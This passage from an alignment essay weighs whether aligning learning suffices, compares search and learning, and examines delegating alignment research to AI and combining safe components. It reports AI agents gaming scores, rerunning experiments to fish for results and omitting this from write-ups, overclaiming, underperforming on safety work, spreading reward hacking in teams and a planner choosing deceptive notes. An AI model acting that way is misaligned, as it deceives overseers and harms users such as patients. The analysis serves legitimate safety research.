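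Christiano's own views strongly support this objection. In his reply to Taylor under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, he called learning the dominant component of powerful AI and the hardest to make safe. He also thought it was the "hard part" of analysing evolution, brain-inspired designs or reasoning, because he got stuck on it when he tried to analyse them. Elsewhere he said that people could definitely make an entire AI out of learning alone. He considered this the most likely possibility, though not a particularly likely one.

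Christiano used these points to decide what to work on first. Someone who rejects premise 1 can draw a stronger conclusion from them. Trained networks have already replaced hand-written chess features and taken over some of the work of tree search. With more training, they might take over what search and deduction still do. If the hard safety problems in those techniques also come from learning, then solving alignment for learning would solve it for AI as a whole.

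### Three meanings of "enough"

The objection could rest on any of three claims:

- learning is dominant now, meaning that it contributes more than any other technique to the best current systems;
- learning is sufficient for any capability, meaning that with unlimited data and compute a learned model could do whatever the other techniques can do;
- learning is sufficient at equal cost, meaning that it could do so for about the same resources.

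Learning's dominance is a reason to study it first, but it doesn't mean developers can do without the other techniques. If a system scores 90 with learning alone and 100 with learning and search, learning is clearly dominant, but a developer who gives up search still scores ten points lower than a rival who uses both.

The claim that one technique is enough for any capability leaves out the resources it would need. In principle, a network could memorise the best move in every chess position, but chess has far more positions than any computer could store. Similarly, Harrow can't keep its clients by telling them that some enormous network would write plans as good as the best of Finch's thousand.

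The objection defeats the argument only if learning can replace every other technique without using more resources. None of the others would then need an aligned counterpart.

### Taylor's three counterexamples

Taylor gave three examples of AI whose power people might not be able to attribute to learning: a system modelled on the human brain, one that evolved in a single large world, and a program written from an understanding of how reasoning works. The evolved system counts as an example only if splitting its world into many small ones would be less efficient. Otherwise the designers might be able to treat each small world as a separate hypothesis and compare the results, much as a learning algorithm does.

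Whether these examples refute the objection depends on how broadly one defines learning. Christiano gave evolution as an example of making AI from learning alone, while Taylor gave it as an example of something ALBA couldn't copy. Both can be right, because ALBA deals with a narrower kind of learning. A broad definition makes it more plausible that learning is enough, but it also means that an aligned version of one kind of learning covers less of what the term includes. According to Taylor, Christiano hoped to analyse evolution as a combination of selection and deliberation, and perhaps to find an aligned version that way. That work would be separate from aligning a network trained by gradient descent.

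### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Similarly, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes predicts a shift from language models to "brain-like AGI", or artificial general intelligence that uses the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent language, science and technology from scratch, without copying a particular brain. Byrnes counts this as machine learning. If that is correct, Taylor's brain-like system is a case of learning after all.

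This supports the objection less than it seems to. Byrnes expects the safety problems of brain-like AI to be closer to those of MuZero than to those of language models. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. A language model mostly writes what a person would write in similar circumstances, so it picks up ordinary human decency along with human skills. A brain-like AI would act on its own plans, and its goals would come from its reward signals.

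Byrnes illustrates the difference with made-up probabilities that a language model will prove a difficult theorem. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining on human text, 1% after reinforcement learning from feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Pretraining therefore doubles the probability about 156 times, and later training doubles it only about eight times. An AI that never learned to imitate human text would have to get the whole improvement in some other way. Methods that make language models safe by drawing out helpful behaviour learned from people would then have little such behaviour to draw out. So learning could remain the dominant technique throughout the shift, and developers would still need a new aligned counterpart for the new kind of learning.

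An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found a much more powerful kind of AI if one were possible. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, with exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. Language models' recent results in mathematics also make a shift to another kind of AI look less necessary than it did in 2025. But the concern doesn't depend entirely on such a shift, because Byrnes thinks language models will become more dangerous if reinforcement learning supplies more of their ability.

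### The bitter lesson names two methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He names two such methods, "search and learning", and says both seem to scale without limit, though people often cite the essay as evidence that learning wins in the end.

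His examples support both search and learning. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and learning played little part. Computer Go improved greatly once researchers combined large-scale search with learning from self-play. Progress in speech recognition and computer vision came mostly from learning.

Sutton's essay is better evidence against Taylor's hand-written reasoning program. Sutton argues that building researchers' own understanding of a subject into a program helps at first and then holds back progress. The same might happen with a program based on a theory of reasoning. But Sutton does want researchers to build in general methods of discovery, and a good enough theory of reasoning could provide one.

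### Chess without search

Chess is a good test of whether learning can replace search, because researchers can turn the search off and measure the difference. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of each legal move's chance of winning. In a game, the network plays the move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

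The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. The tournament in their paper gives a fairer comparison, because every program's rating comes from the same set of opponents.

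| Player | Explicit search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 |
| Leela's value network | No | 2418 |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move | Yes | 2935 |

With a rating 636 points below Stockfish's, the network should score about 2.5% of the available points against it under the usual rating formula. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, also think that calling these networks "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has tested them in games with classical time limits.

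Networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a network rated 2466, compared with 2299 for the 2024 network on the same scale. The new network uses about a third of the compute per move, but it is still nearly 400 points below Leela's 2024 rating with search. To build the strongest possible engine, Monroe and colleagues put the network back into Leela's search, and that combination beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

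Search also helped produce these networks. Stockfish needed the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to label the 2024 training data. The 2026 network learned from games in which an earlier Leela searched 600 positions before each move. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a similar network through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved slightly more puzzles but played no better or only slightly better than before.

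The 2024 network is not quite "without search", because it compares all the legal moves, which is a search one move deep. Monroe and colleagues' network gains 92 points when it does this instead of choosing a move directly. The 2024 network also tended to play indecisively when it was winning easily, so its developers had it consult Stockfish when it rated all of its top five moves as almost certain to win.

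Imitating a search is harmless in chess, because the rules determine who won. But if a search is unsafe, a model trained to imitate it can learn its faults. About one in 10,000 of the original model's plans contains a hidden penalty clause, compared with 9.5% of Finch's winning plans. If Harrow tried to catch up with Finch by training its model on those winners, the model would learn to write such clauses nearly a thousand times as often, even with no search running.

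### How much search a better network replaces

A chess network can play much better with search than without it. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network for two and a half days. On Braun's scale, its rating is 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The gains shrink as the search grows, but Braun estimates that even 100,000 searches take less than five seconds per move.

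A well-trained network can sometimes do without search. *CHSM8* (2026) compares three networks that choose moves directly with ChessLFM, which gains about 310 points from a search that makes each move take 30 times as long. Two of the three narrowly beat ChessLFM with search in direct play, though it did better than they did against Stockfish. Learning can replace search against a weaker network, but the strongest chess programs use both.

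Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute can replace search in the game Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and varied how much each one searched before a move. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move. This trade-off held until the network was playing without search.

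Jones had expected search to improve play with much less compute than training. He explains the result by noting that search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise. Training therefore takes more compute, but it improves play in every later game.

Whether learning is as cheap as search thus depends on how many decisions the model makes. Suppose a model costs $1 million to train and spends $0.15 on search for each decision. At Jones's rate, another $9 million of training would cut the search to $0.01 per decision. The extra training would pay for itself after about 64 million decisions. If the model makes only a thousand decisions, search costs $150 in total, and the extra training would save only $140 of that.

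For language models, the rate depends on the kind of training. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare scaling up reinforcement learning with scaling up run-time compute. Matching the gain from 100 times as much run-time compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, if the $1 million in the example pays for reinforcement learning, cutting the cost of search from $0.15 to $0.015 per decision would cost another $99 million, which would take about 730 million decisions to recover.

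Scaling up pretraining seems to help more than scaling up run-time compute by the same factor. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimates that 100 times as much pretraining has roughly the same effect as 1,000 times as much run-time compute, and calls this an educated guess. The estimate draws partly on Jones, although Jones's rate for the game Hex would make the second figure only about 225.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The limited data are a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 10,000. Falling costs make heavy use of run-time compute more affordable, but they don't show that training can replace it.

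A defender of the objection could answer that reasoning models spend much of this run-time compute on long chains of thought, which they learned to use in training. That is fair, though it again raises the question of whether alignment training also makes a learned planner safe. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* points out that performance rises steadily only if the amount of text grows exponentially. If ten times as much reasoning adds five points to a score, the next five points take another tenfold increase.

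Developers can also combine training and search. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when the compute budget includes repeated attempts at each task, the best choice is consistently a smaller model trained on more data than the usual rules recommend. A smaller model takes less compute to run many times, so a developer who expects to use search will train a different model from one who doesn't.

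### A search for rare curves

In 2026, AI systems helped break a series of records in number theory, all of which depended on search. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. (A curve of rank 0 has at most finitely many.) Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so mathematicians look for curves with higher and higher ranks.

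The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. That record stood for 18 years, until he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the systems engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they found both within a few days, using an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt.

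The record has since risen to 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page kept by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, gives one such curve and its 32 independent points, so other mathematicians can check the claim by computer. Quanta Magazine reports an estimate that the people involved have searched about 10¹⁹ curves with AI's help and found three of rank at least 32.

All the new curves come from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. The AI-assisted searchers applied it on a far larger scale, and one of them, Samuel Li, also found several other surfaces that work about as well. But Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, saw no sign that any person or computer had a method for producing arbitrarily high ranks.

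Learning clearly mattered, since a language model went from a simple prompt to two records in days. Yet no model has learned to write down a record curve without searching for it. A record also needs only one success, so the compute used for extra training can't be spread over millions of later uses. Learning is least likely to be enough for this kind of task when compute is held equal.

The curve search, however, did not need a new aligned counterpart, because mathematicians can check each result exactly. Harrow has a harder problem when a supermarket chain asks it to negotiate a single 20-year supply contract. More training might pay for itself across the millions of small restocking orders that Harrow handles, but it is a very expensive way to improve one contract. Finch can compare 1,000 drafts of the contract for almost nothing, but neither company has a reliable way to tell which draft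 is best.

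## The objection that an aligned learner could handle the rest

Harrow could ask its model for help with the contract. The model tries to do what clients want, and it may become better at research than anyone Harrow employs. It could then work out which tools are safe, refuse to use the others, and invent the aligned form of search that nobody has found. If so, people need an aligned counterpart only for learning, because the aligned learner can handle every other technique, including future ones.

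Some of these abilities would help Harrow more than others. Refusing unsafe tools would change nothing, because Harrow already refuses to search and is losing clients as a result. Picking safe tools helps only where safe tools exist. For Harrow to catch up with Finch, the model would have to invent the missing aligned counterpart, so the objection depends on how well and how quickly an aligned learner could do alignment research.

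### Problems a trustworthy person would have too

Christiano's description of his task gives the objection some support. He told Dai that he wasn't currently trying to solve alignment for every possible future technique. His test, described earlier, leaves out any problem that "a secure human" would face too, such as building another AI or founding an organisation with a precise and permanent mission statement.

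The test sorts problems but doesn't solve them. Christiano said that an aligned AI would at least try to solve the problems he leaves out, but that it might fail and might be bad at the next round of the alignment problem. Suppose Harrow hired an honest, hard-working buyer and asked for a safe way to search over contracts. The buyer wouldn't cheat Harrow, but probably wouldn't find such a method.

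Dai worried that separating motives from competence makes some urgent problems look less important than they are. For instance, an AI that sincerely wants to help could produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realise fairly easily that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai replied that realising this is easy but helping is much harder, and that an AI with little idea of what matters can't tell which actions are high-impact. Harrow's model could similarly know that it needs a safe form of search but have no idea how to build one.

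### Toasters, SAT solvers and textbooks

An aligned learner would also have to decide which tools made by others it can trust. Christiano and Dai argued about this in the comments on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*. Christiano imagined that he reasoned flawlessly and had a toaster built by an ordinary engineer who was less capable than him in every respect. He had watched the whole construction for tricks and checked that the toaster made toast, but he had no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer designed it. He asked whether this would make it irrational to use the toaster, then asked the same about a relativity textbook and a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

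Dai assumed that the reasoner was an AI and had a different answer for each case. The toaster is harmless because a good reasoner doesn't let food influence its conclusions, and this should be easy to show. The solver is safe for certain purposes because the AI can verify the solver's answers. The AI may be able to check directly that nothing in the textbook would manipulate or bias a reader.

Dai was worried about "opaque" tools, meaning complex objects that nobody designed to be easy to reason about. A typical microprocessor is opaque because it may have hidden flaws or backdoors, while one designed to be provably correct is not. A network trained to imitate people is also opaque.

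Christiano wasn't persuaded. He said he trusts his own future reasoning, even though he is happy to keep using toasters and textbooks that he doesn't fully understand. Dai thought this trust comes from experience, since people have read many of other people's textbooks and rarely suffered lasting damage to their thinking. That experience may not carry over to a world with superintelligent AI. A textbook could contain subtle mistakes that are harmless today only because nobody can exploit them.

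Christiano also doubted that verifying a solver's answers is enough. He wrote that answers chosen by an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything." Dai asked whether they would at least be safe for breaking encryption.

Both had a point, because the danger depends on how much choice the solver has. If only one key decrypts a message, the solver must return that key or fail, and its motives make no difference. But if 1,024 delivery schedules satisfy every condition Harrow has written down, a hostile solver can return the one that does the most damage in ways the conditions don't mention. It could also use its choice to pass ten bits of information to an accomplice, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

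### What is cheaper to check than to produce

The exchange suggests a criterion for what an aligned learner can safely take from an untrusted source. Checking the output must take much less work than producing it, and anything that passes the check must be acceptable.

| Output | Is it cheap to check? | Is anything that passes acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| The key to a cipher | Yes, by decrypting a message | Yes, if only one key works |
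| A delivery schedule | Yes, against the written conditions | Only if they cover everything that matters |
| A claim that a formula has no solution | Only if there is a short proof | Yes |
| A 20-year supply contract | Its forecast is, but its results are not | No, because a good forecast can hide a bad contract |
| A new form of search | Its power is, but its safety is not | No, because tests can miss rare harmful plans |

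The last row is the one that matters for delegation. Harrow could soon find out whether a proposed form of search produces plans as good as Finch's. But Harrow would have to read far more to show that the search almost never picks a plan with a hidden penalty clause, and it might still fail on a kind of contract that the test left out. The same criterion applies to people who receive research from an AI they don't fully trust.

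### Research with and without a score

AI agents already do well at research when a program can score every attempt. Prime Intellect had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closes 81.7% of the gap, but no run by any model produced a fundamentally new method.

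Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a technique for improving a model after pretraining. The evaluation compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

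Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training down. With the same training time, and excluding the gain that came from breaking the rules, it achieved 15%. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

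Newer models also fell short of SDPO, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. So an aligned learner might fail to make a counterpart work even if it had the right idea.

Some research has no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The first question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The second was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect data unlike its training data, which is close to the problem of recognising unfamiliar plans. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for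 experiments. The papers' authors graded the results 2 and 1 on a conference's six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, sometimes for the same faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it attempted one of the questions.

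This is limited evidence, because there were only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues find it hopeful that the AI reviewers seemed better at judging research than the agents were at producing it. If so, developers could use such reviewers to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

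*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers many more cases, with eight models attempting 100 research tasks each. In 78.1% of the 800 runs, the agent claimed more than its results supported, and in 82.5% it knew of a flaw and left it uncorrected. The eight models include small ones such as GPT-5 mini and none of the strongest from late 2026, so these rates may already be out of date. OpenAI's mathematical results show that a recent model can do original research when a proof can settle whether the answer is right, but a proposal for safe search over contracts would come with no such proof.

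### Alignment research by AI

Some alignment problems do have a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

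The success was narrower than the score suggests. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. For example, an agent could change its answer to one test question, submit again, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose.

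Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten known failures, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and kept improving on the ones that scored well. For all ten failures, the top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Human researchers had offered ideas for seven of the failures, and on those the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

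*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on this work, describes the closest experiment so far to the delegation proposed in the objection. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. As far as the audit can measure, a weaker model therefore achieved most of what Anthropic's full training did.

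These agents were themselves running a search, with the tests as its evaluator. They tried many methods, kept the best scorers, and sometimes exploited the scoring. In the study of ten failures, a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, though none of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the danger by choosing failures that public tests can measure. If Harrow's model searched this way for a safe form of search, it would rely on the technique it was meant to make safe, with a much less reliable evaluator.

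*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has no reliable evaluator. For instance, someone has to judge how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use, and people may be systematically wrong about this. If developers train AI researchers to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. This can happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

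They also warn against treating papers as independent evidence when they share an assumption. Suppose a new model initially has a 50% chance of secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on one assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers show nothing, the chance falls only to about 5%. Other fields can correct such errors over time, but here people might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

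Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if training rewards only results, because the agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

An AI may also do less than its best. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that did so on purpose would not be the aligned learner the objection assumes, but someone who saw only its poor results might conclude that the problem was too hard.

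### Whether the counterpart arrives in time

Even a model that is very good at research can invent an aligned technique too late. In the earlier example, companies like Finch start with 10% of the market and grow by 50% a year, while companies like Harrow grow by 20%. If Harrow's model invents an equally good aligned form of search after three years, and all the companies then grow at the same rate, companies like Finch keep about 18% of the market. They keep 30% if the invention takes six years, and 51% if it takes ten.

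AI is also speeding up the work that creates new techniques. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic has doubled in a year, largely because AI speeds up its internal development. Suppose a powerful new technique appears every 24 months, and finding its aligned counterpart takes 12. Developers then lack a counterpart for the latest technique half the time. If AI makes capability research four times as fast but alignment research only twice as fast, both intervals become six months, and developers always lack a counterpart for the latest technique.

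*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives a reason to expect such a difference. Its agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and measuring them may take many long runs, whereas feedback on capability is easier to get. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Such work may be enough to keep capability rising, but an aligned form of search could require a new paradigm.

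In *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if current trends continue, but might not. If they do, an aligned one might find the missing counterparts very quickly, but people would have little time to make sure it was aligned before relying on it.

Delegation could save today's researchers a great deal of work. They don't need to prepare a counterpart for a technique that nobody has invented, and they may not have to finish the one for search. But if search has no practical substitute, somebody still has to make it safe, and delegation passes that work to their successors. Harrow loses its clients if the work fails, whether its staff or its model was responsible for it.

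The successors also have to stay aligned. If each generation of AI has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is about 60%. At 99% per handover, it is about 90%. People can improve these odds by checking each generation's work before they hand over more of it, as long as they can follow that work.

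## Whether safe components stay safe when combined

Even if researchers or their AI successors produce aligned versions of learning, search, planning and deduction, developers would still have to connect them. Christiano anticipated this when he hoped for versions of each ingredient that are "safely composable" as well as safe, though he didn't spell out what that requires.

### What "composable" means

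Let *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ be components, each with a safety standard that developers can test separately, and let *J* be the set of ways in which developers will join them. The components are composable under *J* if this implication holds:

if every *c*ᵢ meets its own standard, then *j*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) is safe for every *j* in *J*.

Ways of joining components include passing one's output to another, running one many times while another picks the best result, and training one to imitate the rest. The choice of *J* matters a great deal. For example, Harrow and Finch's purchasing model is much safer when clients get its first plan than when Finch joins it to a search. *J* has to include any method developers will find profitable, even if the components' designers advise against it.

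*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a stricter view from safety engineering, that only a whole system in use can be safe, including the people, organisations and economic pressures around the software. That is a fair warning about safety claims that leave out how the component will be used. But a component could still stay safe under a stated list of uses, much as a fuse is reliable within its rated current.

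If combining safe components doesn't guarantee a safe system, developers have to test each combination as a whole. Four components can form 11 combinations of two or more, and ten can form 1,013, not counting the different ways to connect them.

### An accurate predictor and a faithful planner

Suppose Harrow builds two new components. A predictor estimates the probability that a supermarket manager will approve a proposal, given the plan and its covering note. It is accurate, in that managers approve 70% of the proposals to which it assigns 70%. A planner, which has no goal of its own, takes any target and finds the option that scores highest on it. Both pass their tests, and Harrow combines them by having the planner search for the proposal with the highest predicted probability of approval.

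The best honest proposal has a 70% chance of approval. Adding a false note that a rival will buy the supplier's last stock tonight raises the chance to 90%. The predictor estimates both chances correctly and the planner correctly picks the higher one, so the system lies to managers even though both components meet their specifications.

A search that exploits a learned evaluator usually exploits its errors. This predictor makes no errors, and its accuracy causes the harm. A less accurate predictor that hadn't learned how managers react to false deadlines would rate both notes at 70%, so the planner would have no reason to prefer the lie.

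The same components are harmless in other systems. Managers could use the predictor to find out which kinds of notes sway them too easily, and the planner could look for short delivery routes. Harrow went wrong by making approval the planner's target, but neither specification included a warning against doing so.

Safe components can also become unsafe together when none of them pursues a target. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with three capabilities and one rule. One program has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and any system with both can reach a forbidden capability *f*. At a bank, for example, one program might look up customers' passwords but be unable to move money, while another moves money for anyone who supplies a password. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks,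 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once, though this doesn't measure how often such steps lead to harm.

Spera's proof is about what systems can do, whereas alignment is about what they try to do. When the bank connects the two programs, it loses its protection if it relied on neither being able to steal, but it might keep it if it relied on neither trying to steal.

### A property that joining preserves

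Developers could look for one property that every component has and every way of joining components preserves, instead of writing a separate specification for each component. A system built one join at a time would then have the property too. With four components and three ways of joining them, this takes seven checks, however large the system.

One candidate specification is never to choose an action because it deceives someone. Harrow's planner meets its own specification but fails this one. To comply, it needs a predictor that identifies which notes are deceptive, as well as the chance of approval. Harrow could train the predictor to estimate whether managers would still approve after learning all the relevant facts. If the predicted approval of the false note then falls to 40%, the planner will choose the honest one. But Harrow now needs data on what well-informed managers approve, which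 is harder to collect.

Dai asked Christiano why learning itself has to be aligned, when it might be enough for it to be "well-understood and well-behaved" and serve as a part in a larger aligned design. Christiano replied that developers would need learning to be benign, corrigible or something similar, whether they used it directly or inside a larger system. By benign he means that it doesn't actively optimise for anything bad.

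Engineers could understand the predictor completely and it would still help the planner lie, which supports Christiano's doubt about Dai's standard. A benign predictor isn't enough either. Christiano has pointed out that a window is benign, and the predictor is benign in the same sense, but the planner and the way Harrow connects it also have to be free of harmful optimisation.

Christiano has said that his argument doesn't assume that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from particular pressures to optimise for the wrong thing, and he aims to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without adding such pressures. A critic doubted that this is possible when no part understands the whole. Well-meaning people could carry out a computer's operations by hand, each following simple rules, without knowing whether the computation served a good purpose.

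*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an explanation of amplification that Christiano endorsed, gives a simpler example. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of agents proposes increasing views. Another group, which doesn't know why views matter, does this by counting every view three times. Each group does its job, but revenue doesn't increase.

The same problem grows when agents delegate through a chain of other agents, because small distortions add up, as they can over generations of AI. The FAQ proposes preserving corrigibility, which it describes as alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible agent asks when it is unsure. If each handover has a 1% chance of distorting the goal, but asking repairs an existing distortion half the time, the chance that the goal is distorted levels off at about 2%.

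This works only if the caution survives each handover. If each handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently destroying it, about 10% of chains will have lost it after 100 handovers. Christiano thinks sufficiently corrigible agents will want to become more corrigible, which would make such losses rarer. But the FAQ describes preserving alignment through amplification as an open question.

### Experiments with teams of agents

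*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that behave well alone still do so in groups. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

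Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only one point with Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

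Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one module, and often nobody tested the whole program or fixed the harm it caused. Across the five models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to four points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

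Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and was allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents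 who then saw these cheats still cheated.

Some of this came from the automatic check rather than the teammates. When single agents read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 44% cheated, compared with 6% of team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. This result is more directly relevant to combining different techniques, because it shows a learned model behaving differently once it is told how an evaluator will score its work.

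Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. We would expect this result from a property that survives when components are combined, although Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

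In both studies the agents on a team had the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user and had all the agents share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios. When Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, they achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Agents that each try to do what their own user wants can therefore leave the users as a group worse off.

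Many of these failures came from poor coordination rather than motive. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, one user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had read the request before committing in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent then met the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the rule. The rule improved results by changing the connection between the agents, without changing the agents themselves.

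### From copies of a model to different techniques

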